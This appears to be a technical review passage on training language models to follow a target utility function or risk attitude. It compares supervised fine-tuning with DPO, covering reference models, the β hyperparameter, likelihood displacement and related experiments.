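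A worked answer includes the calculation. For the example pair, it would take the logarithm of each payoff, arrive at 5.85 for A and 4.81 for B, and end with "A". The loss is now the sum of −ln P over every token of the answer, where P is the token's probability given the question and the tokens before it. The text contains the utility function, so a single example identifies it as logarithmic. The final letter is one token among many and is almost certain after the calculation, so training mostly teaches the model to write this kind of calculation. Sampled labels fit badly with worked answers, because an answer that computes 5.85 for A and 4.81 for B but ends with "B" would teach the model to ignore its arithmetic.

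Experimental evidence suggests that stating a rule in the training answers helps a model apply it to new kinds of question. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3 4B on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it questions unrelated to maths. After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. It boxed 97.4% when the loss excluded the boxed answer, so it needed no direct training on the behaviour.

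The content of the sentence explains only part of this effect. A neutral sentence saying that the question came from a larger set of problems raised the rate to 62.5%, and the researchers have no explanation for that. The experiment supports putting the rule in the training text. But boxing an answer is much simpler than applying a utility function, so the experiment cannot show that a model which recites a utility function will calculate with it correctly.

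Training on worked answers may also weaken a model's other abilities. In further experiments, de la Fuente and Conmy found that training Qwen3.5 4B on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 lowered its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, more than training it on reasoning that Qwen had rewritten itself. However, training on Qwen's rewrites instilled the intended trait less strongly. Calculations from a fixed template are not in the model's own style either, so using them to teach a utility function could cause a similar loss of ability.

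### Training towards a citizens' assembly

In the main study with soft targets, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a group. They had found that language models hold fairly coherent preferences, some of them objectionable, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others. They proposed "utility control", which replaces a model's preferences with those of a chosen person or group, and tested it using a simulated citizens' assembly, modelled on the panels of randomly selected citizens that some governments consult.

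Each question offered two outcomes, which could be as different as receiving a kayak and a new national carbon tax. Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens per question, with profiles from US census data and a randomly assigned political party. The share of votes for an outcome became its soft target, so four votes out of six gave a target of 67%. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 questions. To preserve the model's general abilities, they added a second loss term that kept its internal activations on ordinary text close to their original values.

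On 2,550 further questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that SFT on soft targets can change a broad set of preferences. However, the questions came from only 373 outcomes, each of which appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test consisted largely of new pairings of outcomes the model had already seen. A model could do well just by learning roughly how popular each outcome was.

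Six votes are also a rough measure of opinion. If 60% of all simulated citizens would favour an outcome, the share in favour on a panel of six has a standard error of 20 percentage points. The votes need not follow any utility function either. A lottery program can compute exact choice probabilities from a known utility function, so soft targets suit risk attitudes better than assemblies.

### Training self-interested and moral agents

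*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* used worked answers and an explicit utility function. The self-interested agent maximises its own expected payoff. The moral agent also asks what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy, an idea taken from Kant's ethics. Its utility is

(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if both players act alike

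with κ = 0.5. The team wrote 400 worked answers for each agent, all about the sequential prisoner's dilemma. A typical answer for the self-interested agent assumes that a second player returns cooperation 28% of the time and cooperates after a defection 11% of the time. With the payoffs in that example, cooperating first earns 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 and defecting first earns 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72. The answer therefore recommends cooperating as first player and, after comparing the payoffs directly, defecting as second player.

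For 80% of the examples, the team chose payoffs for which the target agent's best strategy differed from that of other types, such as altruists. This makes each label more informative about the target. At test time the agents had to reply within 20 characters, which left no room for a written calculation. Before training, GPT-4o returned cooperation in 98% of cases and hardly responded to the payoffs. After training, the self-interested agent never returned cooperation, while the moral agent did in 89% of cases.

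The team also refitted a utility function to the agents' choices. Two of its parameters, guilt about earning more than the other player and envy when the other player earns more, were zero in both targets.

| Parameter | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested agent (target) | Moral agent (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral weight κ | 0.05 | 0.17 (0) | 0.41 (0.5) |
| Guilt | 0.61 | 0.22 (0) | 0.44 (0) |
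| Envy | 0.04 | −0.03 (0) | −0.01 (0) |
| Choice sensitivity k | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The moral agent's κ came close to its target, but most of GPT-4o's guilt remained. The self-interested agent lost most of the guilt, but its κ moved away from zero. The researchers suggest that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act as it does, or that the training set was too small. The fall in k is also unexpected, because the worked answers always gave the best strategy, which should make choices more sensitive to utility. A lower k suggests that the fitted function describes the trained agents' behaviour less sharply than it described GPT-4o's.

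### Preference or imitation

The SFT loss only rewards matching the labels on the training questions, and many rules can produce the same labels there. This gives some support to the common objection that SFT teaches a model to imitate answers without acquiring the preference behind them. If a preference is just a pattern of choices, as economists usually assume, the issue is how far the pattern extends beyond the training questions.

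Models trained on identical labels can learn different rules. Anthropic fine-tuned two models on the same data about preferences for certain cheeses. Earlier training had attributed those preferences to affordability for one model and to favouring America for the other. After fine-tuning, each model generalised to the value it had learned earlier. Minimising the loss on the training questions may remove the starting model's preferences from its answers to those questions, but what the model learned before still affects its answers to others.

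The self-interested agent provides some of the clearest evidence for the objection. It cooperated as first player in every test game, including one where its stated beliefs implied that cooperating would earn about 27 points and defecting about 50. The researchers suspect this came from the selected training examples, many of which had cooperation as the best first move. The agent seems to have learned to give this frequent answer, either along with the calculation or instead of it.

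The agent's choices in other games also suggest that it did not learn general self-interest. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who then shares the proceeds or keeps more of them. The second player's decision has the same payoff structure as replying to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and a self-interested agent would always keep the money. The trained agent never returned cooperation in the game it had trained on, but it shared the proceeds 55% of the time in the trust game. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it, the agent always rejected 15 points even when rejecting left it with 10.

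But imitation of the training answers alone would not explain everything. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o shared the proceeds of the trust game 95% of the time, so training on a different game did move the agent towards self-interest. The moral agent also responded to payoffs. It returned cooperation in every case in five games, but in only 32% of cases in the sixth, the only one where mutual cooperation yielded less than the average of exploiting and being exploited.

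The two agents also behaved differently in a simulated market with two sellers. When the prompt encouraged competition, the self-interested agents set prices around the competitive equilibrium of 1.47, the moral agents often set them slightly below it, and GPT-4o without the fine-tuning stayed above it. The team ran each combination only three times, so the evidence is modest, but the training answers included nothing comparable to these prices.

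Mazeika and colleagues argue that utility control changes a model's preferences and not only its outward behaviour. Their best evidence is a separate measure of how far the model's answers to open-ended questions maximise its utilities, which was 36.6% before training and 30.0% afterwards. If training had changed only the letters the model chose, its open-ended answers should have continued to follow the old preferences, and the score against the new ones should have dropped further. However, the old preferences already agreed with the assembly on 73.2% of questions, so part of the 30.0% could reflect this overlap. Scoring the trained model's open-ended answers against the old utilities would help distinguish the two explanations.

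Changing the format of the question directly tests whether a model has learned risk aversion. Zhang and colleagues had found that training on worked answers also made choices safer at far larger stakes. Following them, Dhoot and colleagues trained models on 1,000 worked answers for the CARA target. They then hid the decision inside a longer task, required a tool call, replaced the probabilities with words such as "likely", or removed the list of options and let the model decide how much to bet. In that last format, the SFT models often kept their training template, which has the form of a risk-averse calculation, but put the whole budget on the gamble.

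The result depended on the model family. Qwen-based models trained on benchmark answers, including some trained with DPO, made the target's choice only 46% to 57% of the time, averaged over these formats. Gemma models trained on the same data did much better. Worked answers can therefore teach a risk attitude that carries over to other formats, but the training loss does not guarantee that it will.

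Later training can also undo what SFT has taught. De la Fuente and Conmy took a model trained to follow a written set of values and gave it further SFT on harmless, unrelated data. The trained behaviour could disappear while the model's general abilities remained. The behaviour lasted better when the original training had included the model's own answers to ordinary questions.

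## What does DPO teach when it compares the model with a fixed reference?

SFT and DPO can learn from the same labels. At its optimum, SFT replaces the starting model's choice probabilities with those of the labels, whereas DPO adds the labels' preference to the starting model's preference, which the frozen reference model preserves.

### From a penalised reward to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed the method as a shortcut through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them, which gives every answer y a score r(y). They then train the language model to maximise

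average reward − β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln( P(y) / P_ref(y) ) over the trained model's answers y, where P(y) is the trained model's probability of giving y and P_ref(y) is the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new set of probabilities

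P*(y) = P_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes them sum to one. The objective then equals β ln Z minus β times the divergence of P from P*. The first term does not depend on P, and the second is smallest, at zero, when P = P*. The best model therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the answer's reward.

Computing Z would require a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

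r(y) = β ln( P*(y) / P_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

Read this way, any model is the optimum for some reward, its implicit reward. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that one answer beats another as σ( r(first) − r(second) ). Since Z is the same for both answers, it cancels. Putting the implicit reward into this probability and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( P(chosen) / P_ref(chosen) ) − ln( P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected) ) ] )

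Minimising it needs no separate reward model and no sampling of answers during training.

The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for labels sampled by the logit choice rule, with a reward equal to k times the expected utility, whereas for human judgements it is an assumption that may be wrong. Fixed labels fit the theory less well, because always choosing the same option from a pair implies an infinite gap in reward.

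### The optimum for two one-letter answers

When the answers are "A" and "B", the square bracket is m − m_ref for a label of A and the negative of that for a label of B, where m_ref is the reference model's log-odds. If a share q of the labels is A, the average loss is

−q ln σ( β(m − m_ref) ) − (1 − q) ln σ( −β(m − m_ref) )

This has the same form as the SFT loss on the choice, with β(m − m_ref) in place of m. It is therefore lowest when σ( β(m − m_ref) ) = q, which gives

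m = m_ref + ln( q / (1 − q) ) / β

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves the same result for human raters. The trained model's odds for one response over another equal (reference model's odds) × (raters' odds)^(1/β).

In the example pair, logarithmic utility with k = 1 gives label log-odds of 1.04. If β = 1 and the reference model is indifferent, DPO ends at m = 1.04 and the trained model chooses A 73.8% of the time, as it does after SFT. If the reference model instead has log-odds of −2, it chooses A only 11.9% of the time. DPO then ends at about −0.96, and the trained model chooses A 27.6% of the time. The labels favour A by almost three to one, yet the trained model usually answers B, and at zero temperature it always does. Further training would not help, because the loss is already at its minimum.

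This happens because the original objective penalizes the model for moving away from the reference. If B's reward is zero, A's is 1.04. A model that matched the labels would earn an average reward of 0.77 but incur a penalty of 1.03. At 27.6%, the average reward is only 0.29, but the penalty is 0.09, and no other probability gives a higher reward after subtracting the penalty.

| Reference model's P(A) | Reference log-odds | P(A) after SFT | P(A) after DPO, β = 1 |
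|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9% | −2 | 73.8% | 27.6% |
| 50% | 0 | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| 73.8% | 1.04 | 73.8% | 88.8% |
| 88.1% | 2 | 73.8% | 95.4% |

The case in the third row can easily arise in practice. When no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making a reference by SFT on the chosen answers. If that reference already reproduces the label probabilities, DPO on the same data counts the labels twice, and the model ends up with the right utility function but twice the intended choice sensitivity.

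A reference with its own risk attitude also changes the utility function. If its log-odds are proportional to the gap in expected utility under some function v, then at β = 1 the optimum is an agent whose utility function is a weighted sum of v and the target u. For example, if a risk-neutral reference's log-odds rise by 0.01 for every extra dollar of expected payoff, and the target is logarithmic with k = 1, the resulting utility function is 0.01x + ln x. This function has the curvature of a CRRA agent with γ = 0.5 at a payoff of $100 and γ = 0.09 at $1,000, whereas the target has γ = 1 everywhere. The example pair would not reveal the problem, because both functions favour A and the trained model would choose it 82% of the time.

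DPO preserves position bias in the same way. If the reference model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the first-listed option, showing every training question in both orders removes this bias at the SFT optimum but leaves it intact at the DPO optimum.

### Why DPO is slow to reverse a choice

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so m − m_ref is zero on every question. The loss is ln 2, or 0.693, and each label pushes m with the same strength, β/2, whether or not the model already favours the labelled option. SFT, by contrast, pushes harder when the model favours the wrong option. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows more generally that DPO raises an answer's probability when the answer's true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the model. For option A, the true chance is 73.8%. The implied chance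 starts at 50%, even if the reference strongly prefers B, and the push on m stops when the implied chance reaches 73.8%.

With fixed labels there is no finite stopping point, so enough training would make the model choose A. But the push towards A fades early. If the reference log-odds are −2 and β = 1, the push has fallen to 0.12 by the time the model becomes indifferent, while under SFT it would still be 0.5. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. The loss is already low because the model has improved on the reference, even though it still ranks the answers wrongly.

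Chen and colleagues derived how low the loss must fall before the model ranks a pair correctly. In the example it has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127, and the threshold drops further as the reference's error grows. They also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on human preferences between chat answers. When Pythia's validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gap on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

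Those answers were whole passages of text. The log-odds between two passages add up differences over many tokens and can be far larger than 2, so a wrong preference between two letters should usually be easier to reverse than one between two passages. The formula for the optimum also shows that a β well below 1 gives the labels more weight relative to the reference. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how DPO can fail than of how often it would fail on lotteries.

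Yuan, Yu and colleagues propose a small change to DPO, called HyPO, which treats the reference as giving both answers equal probability whenever it actually gives the rejected answer a higher one. In the example with sampled labels and β = 1, HyPO would give A a probability of about 67%, much closer to the 73.8% target than DPO's 27.6%. It falls short of the target because the reference still affects training on the questions whose label is B. They acknowledge that HyPO can amplify label noise when the reference is right and the label is wrong.

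### What the loss leaves free

The DPO loss depends on P(A) and P(B) only through their ratio. With β = 1 and an indifferent reference, it is exactly the choice part of the SFT loss. It has no format part, so nothing in it keeps probability on the two permitted letters. Suppose one model gives 60% to "A" and 30% to "B", and another gives them 3% and 1%. For a label of A, the second model has the lower DPO loss because its ratio is 3 rather than 2, even though it answers with one of the two letters only 4% of the time.

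Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen answers lose probability even though the loss falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as "yes" instead of "Yes", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

A model can minimise the DPO loss while moving most of its probability to an answer that appears in no training pair. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. The reference gives 50% each to the first and second answers and nothing to the third, and the only training pair favours the first over the second. A model that gives 10% to the first, nothing to the second and 90% to the third minimises the loss. The closed-form solution rules this model out because any answer with zero probability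 under the reference must stay at zero, but the loss doesn't enforce this for the third answer, which never appears in it. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method often used in RLHF, avoids the problem by sampling the model's own answers during training and penalising departures from the reference on those too.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to the derivation. It proves that the DPO loss also follows from a second optimization problem, in which the penalty covers only answers that appear in the training data. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward as those inside, every solution to this problem reduces the probabilities of the training answers to at most 37% (1/e) of their reference values. That condition is plausible for essays or summaries, where two samples are unlikely to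 include the best possible answer, but doubtful for a lottery question whose only valid answers are "A" and "B".

Their experiment trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of summaries for four passes through the data, and displacement persisted throughout. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's in 51.8% of cases after one pass but only 34.7% after four. A modified loss, SquaredPO, strengthens the pull towards the reference for any answer whose probability has fallen. With SquaredPO, only 4.21% of the summaries that initially lost probability kept losing it, and the win rate after four passes was 51.0%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall in probability on test questions.

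### Single letters and worked answers

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen letter, an effect called displacement, because the logits share weights. If a network could adjust each logit separately, a label of A would raise the logit of "A", lower that of "B" by the same amount and leave all others unchanged, so the probability of "A" would never fall. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe the general condition in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. The chosen answer loses probability when the gradients that would raise the two answers point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is large enough, because lowering the rejected answer then lowers the chosen one too.

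They proved that single-token answers avoid this if training changes only the network's last layer and the starting model spreads its probability evenly over several tokens. They also trained GPT-2 small to classify the sentiment of tweets, with the right label as the chosen answer and the wrong one as the rejected answer. The results were consistent with this. The chosen answer gained probability when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It lost some when both answers continued with "sentiment", and lost more when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

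Razin and colleagues nevertheless found severe displacement when the replies were single tokens. Their prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred reply, then ran DPO on one prompt. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3% at its lowest, and most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% when they trained OLMo 1B to prefer it to "Never", while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

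The two results differ mainly because Razin and colleagues let training change the network's internal state as well as its last layer. Each token has an output vector, and its logit measures how well that vector matches the internal state. DPO moves the state along the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. If those vectors are similar, as they may be for "No" and "Never", the difference cancels most of what they share, and a third token can match it better than the chosen token does. The letters "A" and "B" play similar roles in text, so their vectors may be similar too, but neither study tested lottery choices. A researcher who scores a model by comparing P(A) with P(B) would miss probability moving to a third token. Tracking P(A) + P(B) during training, or sampling answers, would reveal it.

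When two worked answers contain the same calculation and differ only in the final letter, the probability of the calculation is the same for both and cancels from the loss. DPO then directly trains only the letter, whereas SFT also trains every token of the calculation. For DPO to teach the utility function itself, the calculations must differ. For example, the chosen answer could use logarithms of the payoffs and the rejected answer plain averages.

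In a simplified model, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues showed that one DPO step raises the probability of the chosen token where the two answers first differ, lowers the probability of the shared tokens after it, and leaves the probability of the text before it unchanged. A long common ending such as "so the expected utility of A is higher" could therefore become less likely even in the correct answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance in maths and reasoning, and notes that displacement is especially harmful there because few answers are correct. Utility calculations also have few correct answers.

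The worst case for training a risk attitude would be a pair of cautious answers, one slightly better than the other. Razin and colleagues observed the equivalent in safety training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs sampled from the model itself. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. The refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, although every label was meant to encourage refusal. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least alike, by a measure based on the model's internal states, raised the refusal rate.

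Another remedy is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, this also prevented the refusal rate from dropping, but raised it less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the fall in the probability of chosen answers was largely absent with such a term, though it includes no run without the term for comparison. The term also helps with lottery choices by pulling the log-odds towards those of the labels. With equal weight on the two losses and β = 1, the probability of A in the example ends at 57%, compared with 27.6% under DPO alone.

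### SFT as a special case, and DPO without a reference

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the link between SFT and DPO extends to answers of any length. It starts from the goal of matching an expert's behaviour while staying close to a reference model, and shows that this is equivalent to finding a reward and the best model for it. With one measure of the mismatch, the objective becomes the ordinary SFT loss plus terms that training cannot change. SFT therefore learns an implicit reward of the same form as DPO's.

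The reference model's probability is one of those constant terms. It has no effect on the gradient, so SFT has no built-in pull towards the starting model. Wang, Cheng and colleagues see this as a weakness and recommend a lower learning rate to compensate. In their tests of instruction following, lowering the SFT learning rate raised the win rate after a later DPO stage by up to six percentage points. When the goal is to change a risk attitude, the missing pull is useful on the lottery questions themselves, because the optimum there doesn't depend on the old attitude.

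Other methods, such as SimPO, remove the reference from DPO. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) describes SimPO as scoring each answer by its average log-probability per token and requiring the chosen answer to outscore the rejected one by a fixed margin. With single letters, β = 1 and no margin, its optimum has the same log-odds as SFT. Adding a margin makes the model favor the better option more strongly than the labels do. With a margin of 1, a model trained on the example would choose A about 85% of the time instead of 73.8%. That may be desirable if the aim is always to pick the better option, but it distorts choice probabilities. Removing the reference does not prevent displacement either, because the loss still depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

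Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the reference term by factors between 0 and 2. For one-letter answers, the optimum is then the label log-odds divided by β, plus the factor times m_ref. A factor of 0.5 would keep half of the reference model's preference.

### Whether to keep the reference

The usual argument for a reference is that a model has many abilities that the training pairs do not test. Rafailov and colleagues say that the penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of answers the reward model judges accurately and preserves the variety of its answers. Chen and colleagues found some support for staying close to the reference. Early in training, the model ranked more pairs correctly, and a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers more often. Once its weights had moved far from the starting point, its rankings kept improving but its answers got worse.

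These reasons matter less when the target is a utility function. A program computes the reward exactly, so there is no imperfect reward model to exploit, and the question allows only two answers. At β = 1, the formula for the optimum resembles Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the labels as the evidence. A prior helps when the labels are scarce or unreliable. But the researcher wants to replace the model's existing attitude, and the reference preserves that attitude on every training question.

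The results for general chat quality are mixed. SimPO beat DPO in all four of Yuan, Yu and colleagues' main settings on length-corrected scores from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. HyPO, which keeps the reference only where its ranking matches the label, beat both. HyPO also used a stronger reference model and an added margin. Without these, its average lead over DPO on Llama 3 models shrank from 8.9 points to 4.7. None of these tests measured a risk attitude.

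The reference also protects other abilities less than DPO's derivation suggests. The DPO loss compares the two models only on the answers in the training pairs, so it doesn't penalise changes on unrelated questions. A more direct approach is to train the model on the lottery choices without a reference and penalise drift on ordinary text separately, as Mazeika and colleagues did. This protects other abilities without building the model's old risk attitude into the training target.

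## What does the scaling hyperparameter β change?

In DPO, β determines how far a fully trained model ends up from the reference model. It also affects how quickly the model changes during training, which most descriptions of β leave out.

### The β of the loss and the sensitivity of the labels

The choice sensitivity k, which some papers also write as β, belongs to the labels and determines how noisy they are. DPO's β belongs to the loss, and a researcher can change it without touching the data. The two meet in the formula for the optimum:

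m = m_ref + (k/β) × ( EU(A) − EU(B) )

If the reference model is indifferent between the options, the trained model follows the target utility function with a choice sensitivity of k/β. Raising k makes it choose the higher-utility option more consistently, while raising β moves its choices closer to random. Because only the ratio matters, doubling both doesn't change the optimum.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that DPO's β is the weight of the KL penalty divided by the scale of the noise in the raters' choices. The usual derivation fixes the noise scale at one, which makes β look like a pure penalty weight. Researchers can't separate the two parts from preference data alone, but with utility labels they know that the noise scale is 1/k. The penalty weight, measured in units of utility, is then β/k, so raising k to make the labels less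 noisy without changing β also weakens the penalty.

Papers also use β in different ways. *MixDPO* (2026) treats β as the strength of people's preferences and lets it vary randomly across a population. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the KL penalty by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty, the opposite of DPO's convention.

### Which option the model prefers, and how often it chooses it

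For the example pair, the label log-odds under logarithmic utility with k = 1 are 1.04, so the target agent chooses option A 73.8% of the time. The table gives the DPO optimum for a reference model that leans towards B and for one that is indifferent.

| β | Log-odds m (reference at −2) | P(A), reference at −2 | P(A), indifferent reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.48 | 18.5% | 62.7% |
| 1 | −0.96 | 27.6% | 73.8% |
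| 0.5 | 0.07 | 51.9% | 88.8% |
| 0.34 | 1.04 | 73.8% | 95.4% |
| 0.25 | 2.15 | 89.6% | 98.4% |
| 0.1 | 8.37 | 99.98% | 99.997% |

A small β reduces the reference's influence on the trained model. The trained model prefers A when β is below 0.52, the ratio of the label log-odds to the size of the reference's lean. But a small β also scales up the label log-odds, so at β = 0.1 the model chooses A almost every time, far more often than the target agent would.

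A smaller β is better if the aim is only to match which option the target prefers, at least when data is plentiful. If the reference model favours B by 2 in log-odds, the trained model still favours B on any question where the label log-odds for A are below 2β. At β = 1, those are the questions on which the target chooses A less than 88% of the time. At β = 0.1, they are only those on which it chooses A less than 55% of the time. The effect of a 0.5 bonus for the first-listed option shrinks in the same way. At β = 1, the bonus can reverse the choice whenever the target's probability is between 38% and 62%, and at β = 0.1, only between about 49% and 51%.

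Matching how often the target chooses each option requires a different β. If the reference is indifferent, β must be 1. In the example with a lean of −2, it must be 0.34, but on a question with the same lean and label log-odds of 0.2, it must be 0.09. If the reference already favours the right option more strongly than the labels do, no positive β works, because DPO can only strengthen that preference. A single β fits every question only if the reference's log-odds are a fixed multiple of the labels', which is unlikely for a model with its own risk attitude.

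β also affects the curvature of the utility function that the model ends up with. With a logarithmic target and the risk-neutral reference from the earlier example, whose log-odds rise by 0.01 per dollar, the trained model maximises 0.01x + (ln x)/β. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the equivalent γ from 0.5 to 0.91 at a payoff of $100 and from 0.09 to 0.5 at $1,000, much closer to the target's γ of 1. The price is a choice sensitivity to the logarithmic part that is ten times too high.

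Sampling error in the labels also has a larger effect as β shrinks. If chance gives 70% A labels instead of 73.8%, the label log-odds fall by 0.19. This lowers the model's optimal log-odds by 0.19 at β = 1 but by 1.9 at β = 0.1. In the limit of no penalty, the best model always gives the answer with the highest reward, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents as preference collapse. For the example pair, the model would always choose A, even though 26.2% of the labels favour B.

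### How β affects the path of training

These optima describe where training ends if it runs long enough. What happens on the way depends on the gradient. For a label of A, the loss pushes the log-odds up with strength

β × σ( −β(m − m_ref) )

The strength of the push starts at β/2, regardless of the reference model's preferences. It falls to 54% of its starting value once the log-odds have moved by 1/β, to 9% after 3/β and to 1% after 5/β. With β = 1, the push has nearly vanished after a move of 5. With β = 0.1, it starts at a tenth of the strength but lasts until the log-odds have moved by about 50, far more than is needed for a choice between two letters. Rafailov and colleagues considered this fading essential because a version of the method without it could make a model's text degenerate.

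With sampled labels, the average push in the example starts at β × (0.738 − 0.5) and falls to zero at the optimum. At β = 0.1 and a reference of −2, the model passes the target's 73.8% while the average push is still about two thirds of its starting size. Nothing in the loss distinguishes that point, and the model would stay there only if the researcher happened to stop training then.

Because β multiplies the gradient, halving it under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) initially has the same effect as halving the learning rate. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3 4B on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between chat answers, with β between 0.0005 and 0.01. The initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%. The model trained with the smallest β hardly moved from the reference, although it should have drifted furthest if β were only a penalty weight. The final KL divergence from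 the reference was highest with β = 0.002, at 0.83 per token, and was 0.54 with β = 0.01.

A simple model reproduces this shape. Suppose training effectively ends once the push falls below some tolerance τ, because of noise in the gradients, a falling learning rate or a limited number of steps. The model then stops when

m − m_ref = (1/β) × ln( β/τ − 1 )

for a fixed label of A. If β is below 2τ, the push is under the tolerance from the first step and the model stays where it is. The distance is greatest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks again beyond that. In the HelpSteer3 runs, τ came out at roughly 0.0006, which puts the peak near 0.0028. Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β. This leaves the optimum unchanged but separates β from the size of the steps.

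Most researchers train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which remove much of this effect. These optimisers divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a constant factor such as β cancels. They also add a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸, to the divisor, and β affects step size only when the gradients are small enough for that constant to make a difference. Kruzhilov estimates that the step is halved at a β of about 10⁻⁵ for one model and 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3 4B. Common values of β are thousands of times larger.

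With AdamW, runs with different values of β should learn at about the same speed at first, and the run with the larger β slows down sooner. Early in training, the models may be hard to tell apart. If training stops after a few hundred steps, the learning rate and the number of steps can affect the final log-odds more than β does. The 99.98% in the table requires the log-odds to rise by more than 10, which may not happen in a short run. β is therefore hard to interpret without the learning rate and training length, and Wang, Li and Chen do not report β at all.

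A researcher can't choose β by comparing losses, because the loss depends only on the product of β and the change in log-odds. In the example, the average loss at the optimum is 0.575 for every β in the table, whether the model chooses A 18.5% or 99.98% of the time. Kruzhilov found the same in practice with two runs on UltraFeedback, another set of chat preferences. One run used β = 0.01, and the other used β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. Their validation losses nearly coincided, but one model was about three times as far from the reference in KL divergence, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair differed in KL divergence by a factor of ten. To compare values of β on lottery questions, a researcher has to look at the log-odds or the choices themselves.

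A large β can nearly stop training on pairs that the model already separates well, a problem that *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes for SimPO, the variant without a reference model. When the chosen answer is ahead by 0.5 in average log-probability per token, the gradient is close to zero at β = 10 but not at β = 5. A larger β therefore concentrates training on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Whether this helps depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains. With utility labels, training would tend to correct which option the model prefers before how strongly it prefers it.

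### Default values and experiments that vary β

TRL, a widely used training library, sets β to 0.1 by default. PyTorch's documentation gives the same default and a typical range of 0.1 to 0.5. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists TRL's other defaults as AdamW, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and no label smoothing, and suggests a rate of about 10⁻⁵ for adapters.

These values come from work on chat answers, where log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens. For one-letter answers with labels sampled at k = 1, a fully trained model at β = 0.1 would have ten times the intended choice sensitivity. A researcher who wants to keep the default β = 0.1 could instead sample the labels with k = 0.1, which has the same optimum as k = 1 and β = 1. However, only 52.6% of the labels for the example pair would then be A, so the model would need far more training data.

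Several recent studies have compared values of β on ordinary text tasks and found small differences. *TrueBrief* (2026) trains Qwen2.5 1.5B to write summaries with β from 0.2 to 0.6. The score for faithfulness to the source ranged from 0.634 to 0.651 and was highest at β = 0.5. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) compares 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for a Mistral model that writes nursing notes. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 14.2, 14.0 and 14.1 respectively. These differences are much smaller than the spread of about 2.9 in each measurement.

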